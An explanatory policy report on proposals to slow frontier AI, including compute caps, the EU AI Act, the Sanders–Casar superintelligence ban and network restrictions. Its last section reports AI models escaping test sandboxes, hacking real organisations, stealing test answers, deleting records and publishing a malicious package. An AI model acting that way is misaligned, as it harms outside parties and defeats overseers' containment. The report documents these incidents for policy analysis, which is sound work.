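# Regulatory proposals to slow frontier AI: purpose limits, incident reporting, network restrictions, and chip and compute controls

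## What does it mean to slow AI by law?

Laws to slow artificial intelligence (AI) aim to make the most capable systems arrive later than they would under competition alone. Proposals range from capping the computing power used for a single model to requiring companies to report accidents. They concern the few companies competing to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, along with a few Chinese rivals. Supporters of slowing want time to learn how to control such systems before they become much more capable. Opponents reply that delay postpones cures and economic growth, and that a country that slows down alone gives up its lead. As of December 2026, no US federal statute limits how fast a company may advance its AI, though members of Congress have introduced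 bills that would.

### From chips to agents

To train a frontier model, developers buy or rent many thousands of specialised AI chips, which very few companies can design or manufacture, and run them in data centres for weeks or months. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the very large set of numbers that determines its behaviour) until its outputs come close to what the developers want.

The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second. If a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, and uses 40% of that capacity, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A thousand such chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days, so a rule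 about total compute can have quite different effects from a rule about chips.

Legislators can use a training compute figure, measured in FLOP, to set a threshold or a cap. A compute threshold triggers a legal duty, such as publishing safety tests, for anyone who trains a model above it. A compute cap prohibits training above it. Either figure becomes outdated as algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, reduces the compute a developer needs for a given capability.

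Running a trained model is called inference. Companies sell inference to customers, but they also run their models themselves, increasingly for AI research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, that the public seems to get a company's strongest models only weeks or months after its own staff have started working with them. The extreme case of using AI for AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Much of the case for slowing AI rests on the fear that this will happen.

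When a company releases a model, it usually keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access. It may instead publish the model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. No later law can recall the downloaded copies. Most frontier models are general-purpose AI, able to do many kinds of task, including ones their developer did not plan for. This creates a difficulty for any law that regulates a system according to its intended purpose, which is the use its provider declares for it. Many frontier models also now work as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without constant supervision, using software tools and often the internet.

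A legislature can intervene at any of these stages, and the choice of stage matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are asking…*, reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law about release would not have covered it. The Trump administration intervened at the release stage in mid-2026, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. Customers had to wait, but a company in that position can keep training its next model.

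### Slowing, pausing, banning and steering

Most people in the debate now prefer the word "pacing" to "slowing". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Under pacing, progress continues but comes later than it otherwise would. A pause stops frontier development for a set time or until some authority lifts it. A ban forbids a kind of system, sometimes with conditions for lifting it. Steering moves effort from some kinds of AI work to others, possibly without changing the overall speed.

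These categories can overlap in actual proposals. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to inference for outside customers. At 100%, this would be a pause, because no chips would remain for training. At 70%, with another 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish, it would be a slowdown, because about 5% would remain for improving capabilities. It would also be a kind of steering, because the chips would stay in use and the company would keep earning money. Another of the group's proposals would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after an AI model finishes training before using it to help with AI research, but would not limit any training run.

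The Institute for Progress proposes something closer to steering AI development. The government would identify which automated research activities carry severe risks and give companies incentives to move people and chips elsewhere, either into applying AI in other fields or into defences and safety research. Its writers argue on Noahpinion that this need not slow innovation overall. That may be true, but it would still slow any developer whose automated research has to wait.

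### Brakes and information

A measure is a brake if it would delay the next frontier model even if every developer complied fully and no official ever acted on the results. A compute cap meets this test if it is set below what developers would otherwise have used. A duty to report accidents does not, since it would add only some hours of paperwork. Measures that fail the test may still supply the information that a brake needs, or help to enforce it.

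| Measure | Where it applies | What it involves | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-purpose limit | Release and use | Providers may offer a system only for declared uses | Brake |
| Network restriction | Training, testing and use | Developers keep AI systems off outside networks | Brake |
| Compute cap | Training | Nobody may train above a set number of FLOP | Brake |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model | A required delay before a new model may serve a stated purpose, such as AI research | Brake |
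| Government approval | Training, internal use or release | The developer may not proceed until an authority agrees | Brake |
| Incident reporting | After something goes wrong | Developers report serious incidents, which each law defines differently | Information |
| Whistleblower protection | Any stage | Staff can disclose dangers or breaches without reprisal | Information and enforcement |
| Chip register | Chips | An official record of who holds which AI chips, and where | Information |
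| Location verification | Chips | A technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is | Information and enforcement |

Some measures could change groups depending on how the law is drafted. An approval requirement barely slows AI development if approval always comes within a day, while a chip register can help slow it if officials can use the register to block sales.

The two groups also depend on each other. To check that companies devote 70% of their compute to customers, the AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties for cheating were harsh, although it would prefer auditors with deep access to the companies. Information can even slow a company that no law requires to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios'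 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had detected it, contained it, and reported it to law enforcement, as Nolan recounts.

### From the 2023 letter to the White House Accord

The modern debate begins on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. That day the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, developers would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The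 letter also called for tracking "large pools of computational capability", which is the idea behind a chip register. By early May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

No leading lab paused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he now calls the situation "totally different".

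Part of the difference is in how the labs themselves work. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude made more than 80% of the code contributions to its codebase, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Yet the company did not call for an immediate pause of its own. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic believed a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Hugging Face breach became public the next month.

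A week after that disclosure, on 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full text on the blog thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warn that capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

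The signers asked for the means to slow down but left open whether or when to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The modesty of the request probably helps explain who signed. Signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August, a small share of the workforce. In an early count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is evidence of worry at the top of these companies, but much weaker evidence of what the typical employee thinks.

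The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists critics' charges of regulatory capture (an industry shaping rules to suit itself) and naivety about China, and their complaint that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The usual answer to that last complaint is that a company which stops alone hands the lead to less cautious rivals. That is a fair reason not to stop alone, but a weaker excuse for not moving more staff and chips into safety work, which Mowshowitz argues would serve each lab's own interests anyway. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained instead that the signers had understated the danger. They wrote that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", when by Soares's account experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%.

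By September some of the people who run the labs were asking for an actual slowdown. On the 12th Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued that companies must slow their gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Amodei took care to add that pacing "does not mean halting model training", a line that The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes alongside a practical doubt: antitrust authorities might not let competitors slow down together. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had meanwhile urged the labs to do just that, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). (State laws of this kind are vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal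 law displaces state laws on the same matter.)

The White House responded on 29 September with the Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's new official term for AI. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls to which the companies committed themselves:

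- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or accessing outside systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

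The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It names no common auditor and no standard method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. By the test above, nothing in it slows AI, because a company could honour all four layers and train its next model as fast as before, unless its own board decided otherwise. The signatories allowed that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

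### Who wants what

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote after Amodei published an outline for legislation in November, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) reports. The Future of Life Institute has gathered 134,015 signatures for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

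Soares's colleagues at MIRI would halt the race by treaty, since a national ban leaves every other country free to continue.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Altman, Musk and Hassabis have backed the general idea of pacing AI development but have given less detail about which laws they would accept.

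The Institute for Progress proposes building up the government's capacity now, without slowing AI development yet. It wants officials to observe automated AI research and invest in verification technology and defences, so that they can act well if the danger proves real and lose little if it doesn't.

Trump and his adviser David Sacks want to press ahead with AI. Basu reports that Trump has vowed not to "stifle" the technology and wants the companies to police themselves, and that Sacks presented the accord as proof that they were already taking responsibility. Many who share this view add that a slowdown would give China the advantage. The AI Futures Project disagrees, arguing that Chinese developers learn from American models, so a slowdown would leave them less capable ones to copy.

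## Could the law confine AI systems to an intended purpose?

Under most product-safety law, a manufacturer must state what its product is for. The maker of a clinical thermometer declares that the device measures body temperature, shows that it does so safely, and is responsible for that use and for any misuse the maker could reasonably have foreseen. This works well for products that do one thing, because an inspector who knows the declared use also knows most of what can go wrong.

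The European Commission built its first draft of the EU AI Act, published in April 2021, on the same idea. The draft defined a system's intended purpose as the use its provider had in mind, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The legal duties attached to a system depended mostly on that description. Providers of systems meant for listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, had to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements, before sale. Providers could often do this assessment themselves. Most other systems carried few duties or none, so the same software could be high-risk in a bank and almost unregulated in a video game.

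The draft did not fit general-purpose models, because the developer of a large language model has no single use to declare. Customers may use it to screen CVs, teach French or write malware. The draft also assigned responsibility awkwardly. A company that turns someone else's model into a CV screener knows how it will be used, but only the developer, who doesn't know the use, can inspect the training data or retrain the model.

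The member states proposed a fix in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their version extended the strictest rules, those for high-risk systems, to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. A provider could avoid these rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, still regulates AI systems by intended purpose but adds a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer sells them. Regardless of intended purpose, developers must document these models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic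 risk, and its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties for that use.

So the EU stopped trying to fit general models into declared purposes. Its rules for these models don't prevent developers from training more general ones, so they don't slow frontier AI. A strict purpose limit would let providers offer a model only for uses they had declared and cleared. That would slow frontier AI by delaying sales, but it would do much less to delay training or a lab's internal research, because purpose rules, like other rules about release, apply only when a product reaches the market.

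### Limiting generality itself

Some critics of the AI race would regulate generality directly. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for this in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. (AGI usually means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine very high capability, high autonomy and great generality. A system that lacks any one of these is easier to manage. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A weak personal assistant may act on its own across many tasks, but it can do only limited harm. A highly capable model that only answers questions relies on people to act on its answers.

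Aguirre would attach the heaviest legal liability to systems with all three properties. Their developers would pay for harm even if they had taken care, a victim could recover the full sum from any one of the companies involved, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers could return to ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault, by documenting a safety case, an argument that the system is weak, narrow, passive or otherwise controllable. Aguirre expects that most companies would then hold off on building full AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

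An advantage of this scheme is that the legislature needn't settle in advance what counts as AGI, which Aguirre admits people will never agree on. Instead, the developer has to prove that its system falls outside the danger zone. But liability deters least where the harm would be greatest, because no company can pay out more than it owns. A programmer can also easily turn a model sold as a question-answerer into an autonomous agent by giving it software tools and feeding its answers back to it as instructions. Aguirre would back liability with licensing and a hard cap on compute.

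The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, worries mainly about generalist agents, meaning systems that autonomously pursue goals across many kinds of task. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" instead. It would form theories about the world and answer questions with honest probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. Such a system would be specialised by function, and might know as much biology, law and engineering as any frontier model. A statute based on this proposal would restrict what a system does with its knowledge, since requiring narrow subject knowledge would rule out the Scientist AI.

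The two approaches may overlap in practice. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) say that a system needs a broad range of skills to operate autonomously in the world, so a collection of narrow tools might be easier to keep under control. If they are right, limiting a system's breadth would also limit its autonomy to some extent.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

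Sanders and Casar would use criminal law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September with a different definition of what it would ban.

The early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the early wording would have banned Astra. By the 23rd the sponsors had raised the threshold. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation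 to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, even if it is not especially general.

The bill also bans systems well below superintelligence if they have what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and one that concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even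 one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. A lab therefore could not keep such a model for its own research, as purpose rules would allow.

One reason to legislate about precursors is that by the time a test confirmed that a system was superintelligent, a ban on building it would already have failed. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for prohibition, also separates superintelligence from its precursors. It calls a ban on new data centres a blunt way of regulating one precursor, and argues that such a ban would leave companies other paths to superintelligence.

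The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, but it imposes extra duties on developers instead of stopping their work. The threshold is low by current standards. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would cross it in about 29 days, and outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, above it.

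The pause would start immediately and have no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Federal agencies commonly take a year or more to write a major rule. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing minimal rules.

Stan reports that after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, altered, or disabled.

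Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. They could also forfeit assets and intellectual property tied to a violation.

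Casar argues that compulsion is needed because companies can revoke a voluntary promise whenever they like. In an NPR interview, printed as WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he answered the worry about China much as the AI Futures Project does, and also called for export controls and a treaty. Some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some natural allies had reservations, including Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. The bill is still in committee.

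### How would anyone measure generality?

Any law of this kind needs a way to tell a general system from a narrow one. Nixon Peabody's *Congressional activity on artificial intelligence is heating up* (2020) describes a 2020 US Senate bill that defined general AI as a notional future system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. The bill defined narrow AI as a system for a specific application, such as translation or playing strategic games. A current chatbot can do both of those and thousands of other things, so it isn't narrow under that bill. But it might not be general either, if its emotional and social behaviour falls short of a person's, and the bill would then have no category for it.

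Later definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how far a system must surpass people and on how many tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The 2025 petition for a prohibition, as quoted by thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

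| Text | What it defines | Required level | Required breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate bill, 2020 | General AI | At least as advanced as a person | The range of cognitive, emotional and social behaviour |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose model | Competent; no comparison with people | A wide range of distinct tasks |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Superintelligence | Substantially smarter than humans | All cognitive tasks |
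| Petition, 2025 | Superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sanders–Casar release, 23 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Exceeds humans | Most domains |

The change from "a broad range" to "most" matters a good deal, and so does which humans the regulator compares the model with. A model may outperform the average adult on nearly every written test but do worse than the best specialist on half of them.

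Counting domains is no easier. Suppose a regulator lists 80 tasks and a model beats human experts on 45 of them. That is 56%, a majority, so the ban applies. Now suppose the developer persuades the regulator to split ten of the other tasks into two each. The model now beats experts on 45 of 90 tasks, exactly half, so it is legal even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Tests of this sort have a deeper problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of generality, because a developer can produce that skill with enough prior knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new input to a similar stored one, which with enough entries could score well on a test without being able to handle anything unfamiliar. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks. A regulator could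 approximate this with secret tasks that it replaced often, though it would need staff able to write a steady supply of them.

Training compute avoids these problems because an auditor can count operations without deciding what intelligence is. But it does not measure generality. A large model trained only on weather data could exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and still only forecast weather, while algorithmic progress lets developers build more general models below that threshold.

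### One model, sold as a medical scribe

These rules can treat the same system very differently. Suppose a company has a general-purpose model that was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and can write software and explain virology. The company sells it only as a medical scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts notes, which the doctor checks.

Under a declared-purpose rule, the company files a description of the scribe along with evidence that its notes are accurate. In Europe a scribe that did no more than this would probably stay off the high-risk list, whereas one that proposed diagnoses would probably count as a medical device and face stricter checks. If a doctor asks the scribe to write a computer program, the doctor has departed from the instructions, but the model can still write the program. The declaration also does nothing about a thief who copies the parameters. (The EU's separate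 duties for general-purpose models would still apply here, because they attach to the model however the company sells it.)

A capability test gives a different answer, which depends on what the testers examine. They will find a narrow system if they test the product on sale, which declines anything except consultations, but a general one if they test the underlying model. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, that model is well above the threshold for advanced AI, so the company would have to stop developing it during the pause. If the model could also automate AI research, even possessing it would be illegal, although customers have only used it to write up medical consultations.

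The third option is a technical restriction, which would make the model incapable of anything else. The simplest version is a filter that blocks requests unrelated to a consultation. Users often find ways around such filters, and anyone who holds the parameters can run the model without one. A more robust restriction would remove the unwanted abilities from the model or never train them in. This would be hard to apply to the scribe, because patients talk about their jobs, their holidays and what they read online, and a useful scribe has to follow all of it.

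### Can developers make a model narrow?

Michaud and colleagues studied how to make a narrow model, either by training it only on the task in question or by cutting down an existing general model.

For the first, they used an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 digits and four switches, and each switch corresponded to its own hidden set of four digits. With one switch on, the network had to give the parity of that switch's set. With all four on, it had to give the parity of all 16 digits in the four sets, which is far harder to learn directly.

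The researchers trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four easy tasks and the hard one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the hard task, and most of those needed only about 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the hard task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they saw five times as many examples of the hard task as the first group. A network trained on the mixture probably learns the four easy parities in one layer and then combines them in the next. A network trained only on the hard task would have no intermediate steps to build on.

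If real skills are layered in this way, AI systems may be unable to learn some narrow skills without broad training. The researchers call their task fairly contrived, and they note that self-driving cars work without broad training on text. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but not how often this is true of skills people would pay for.

Their second set of experiments is more relevant to existing models. It tested pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network, here mostly individual neurons, and usually retraining the rest briefly. The researchers took networks that had learned two separate parity skills and tried to keep one and delete the other. The two were often entangled, so after heavy pruning a little retraining could restore some of the unwanted skill. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole neurons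 towards zero, they could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This result is encouraging, but the networks were tiny.

They then compared pruning with distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one's outputs. On images of handwritten even digits, pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons and less data than distilled networks or ones trained from scratch. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weights language model from Meta, to predict Python code. This again took less data than distillation or training from scratch, though they call the result tentative. But after retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python, so the method had not found a separate "Python part" of the network to keep.

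The researchers didn't test whether the pruned language models had lost their other abilities, which is what matters most to a lawmaker. A smaller model that remains good at Python is cheaper to run, but it may still write phishing emails.

Work on filtering training data gives better evidence that developers can remove a particular ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, and filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported in 2026 that filtering medical content token by token left their largest models about as good at medicine as unfiltered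 models trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

These are strong results, but this kind of filtering produces a model that is still general and lacks only certain abilities. A purpose limit would require a model that is good at one thing and poor at almost everything else. Some abilities on the Sanders–Casar list would also be hard to remove. The ability to automate AI research, for example, draws on programming and mathematics, and a developer that filtered those out would lose many of its customers.

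The findings on pruning and distillation also create a problem for a ban on general models. If the best narrow models start as general ones, the ban would prohibit the models needed to make the specialised tools it is meant to encourage. A legislature could let a few licensed developers keep general models secured and release only narrow models derived from them. That would protect the supply of specialised tools but leave the most capable systems in use inside the companies that built them.

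Michaud and colleagues raise the more basic, unsettled question of whether a general model's ability consists of many separate skills or comes from one unified method of reasoning. If the skills are separate, developers should in principle be able to transfer the ones they want. But if the ability comes from a unified method, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to build.

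### What a limit would cost, and whom it would hit

The most obvious drawback is lost uses. In *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026), a response to the Sanders–Casar announcement, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. Both could be right to some degree. Specialised scientific models below 10^25 FLOP could continue, while a hospital waiting for a better general model would have to keep waiting. A declared-purpose rule would block fewer uses than a pause, but it would still hold up those nobody thought to declare, which are a large part of what customers value in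 a general model.

Paperwork would burden small firms most. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the high-risk rules would cost about €6,000–7,000 for an average system, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. At those rates, a start-up clearing one model for 20 high-risk uses would pay between €180,000 and €290,000 if it had to repeat the whole process for each use. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it might be a year's spare cash for a company of five people. The American bill's 10^25 FLOP threshold spares small developers, since few of them could afford such a training run. The precursor ban has no such exemption in its definition and also covers possession, so someone who had downloaded an open-weights model with one of the six traits could be breaking the law.

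Del Schlangen published the sharpest criticism of that part of the bill in Reason in November 2026, arguing that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Schlangen cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen allows that people could argue over what "greatly" accelerating research means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. But the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

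Schlangen seems to be right about the text, and the sponsors' statements suggest that they would accept much of the criticism. Casar said in the September release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity for AI to develop new AI in place of humans. Casar again names recursive self-improvement as a target in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. When asked in November how a separate ban on it would work, Casar pointed to this bill. Someone who thinks current frontier models are already too dangerous would want the law to cover them.

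That reply works better for some traits than for others. The capacity to automate AI research is at least a plausible step towards superintelligence, but almost any chatbot has the capacity to deceive humans, since it can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel. Read literally, a ban on that trait would cover systems that nobody in the debate considers a threat, and prosecutors would have to decide which ones to ignore. Setting a threshold for each trait, with a named test to measure it, would remove much of the problem.

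The sponsors' summaries include an alternative to destroying a model, in which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This assumes that developers can remove a capability from a finished model and show that it is gone. Researchers have done that in toy networks, and filtering training data can keep some knowledge out of a model from the start, but a frontier model that already had one of the listed capabilities would probably have to be switched off.

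## Should AI systems be cut off from outside networks?

When a developer cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model, a law could still limit what the model can reach. The phrase "network restriction" covers three policies. One would keep models off the internet while developers train and test them. Another would limit the websites, accounts and tools that an agent may use once customers have it. The third would limit which AI chips or data centres can exchange data at high speed, and therefore how large a training run anyone could carry out.

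### Models that left their test environments

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with a mock break-in, in which the model must find information hidden on another machine. They run the exercise in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop the model from affecting anything outside it. In 2026 four developers confirmed that models being tested had entered real organisations' systems.

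The OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face breach were being tested without direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026). They got out by exploiting a software vulnerability. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models.

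Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which its first review had missed. The same outside company had built all four exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case Claude attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, and deleted records. In another it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

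Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later put more of the blame on the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had carried on despite the risk of harm. When researchers replayed the worst incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

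Meta disclosed in early August that a model in development had hacked an outside system. Meta attributed the hack to a testing company's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Google confirmed a similar breakout in September, when The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

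Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. That is a good argument for requiring isolation, whether one blames the model or the network. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A law requiring isolation would have to say whether testers may give models internet access. If they may not, nobody will learn how a model behaves on the real internet until customers have it.

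### OpenAI's pause and offline training

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped all frontier research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

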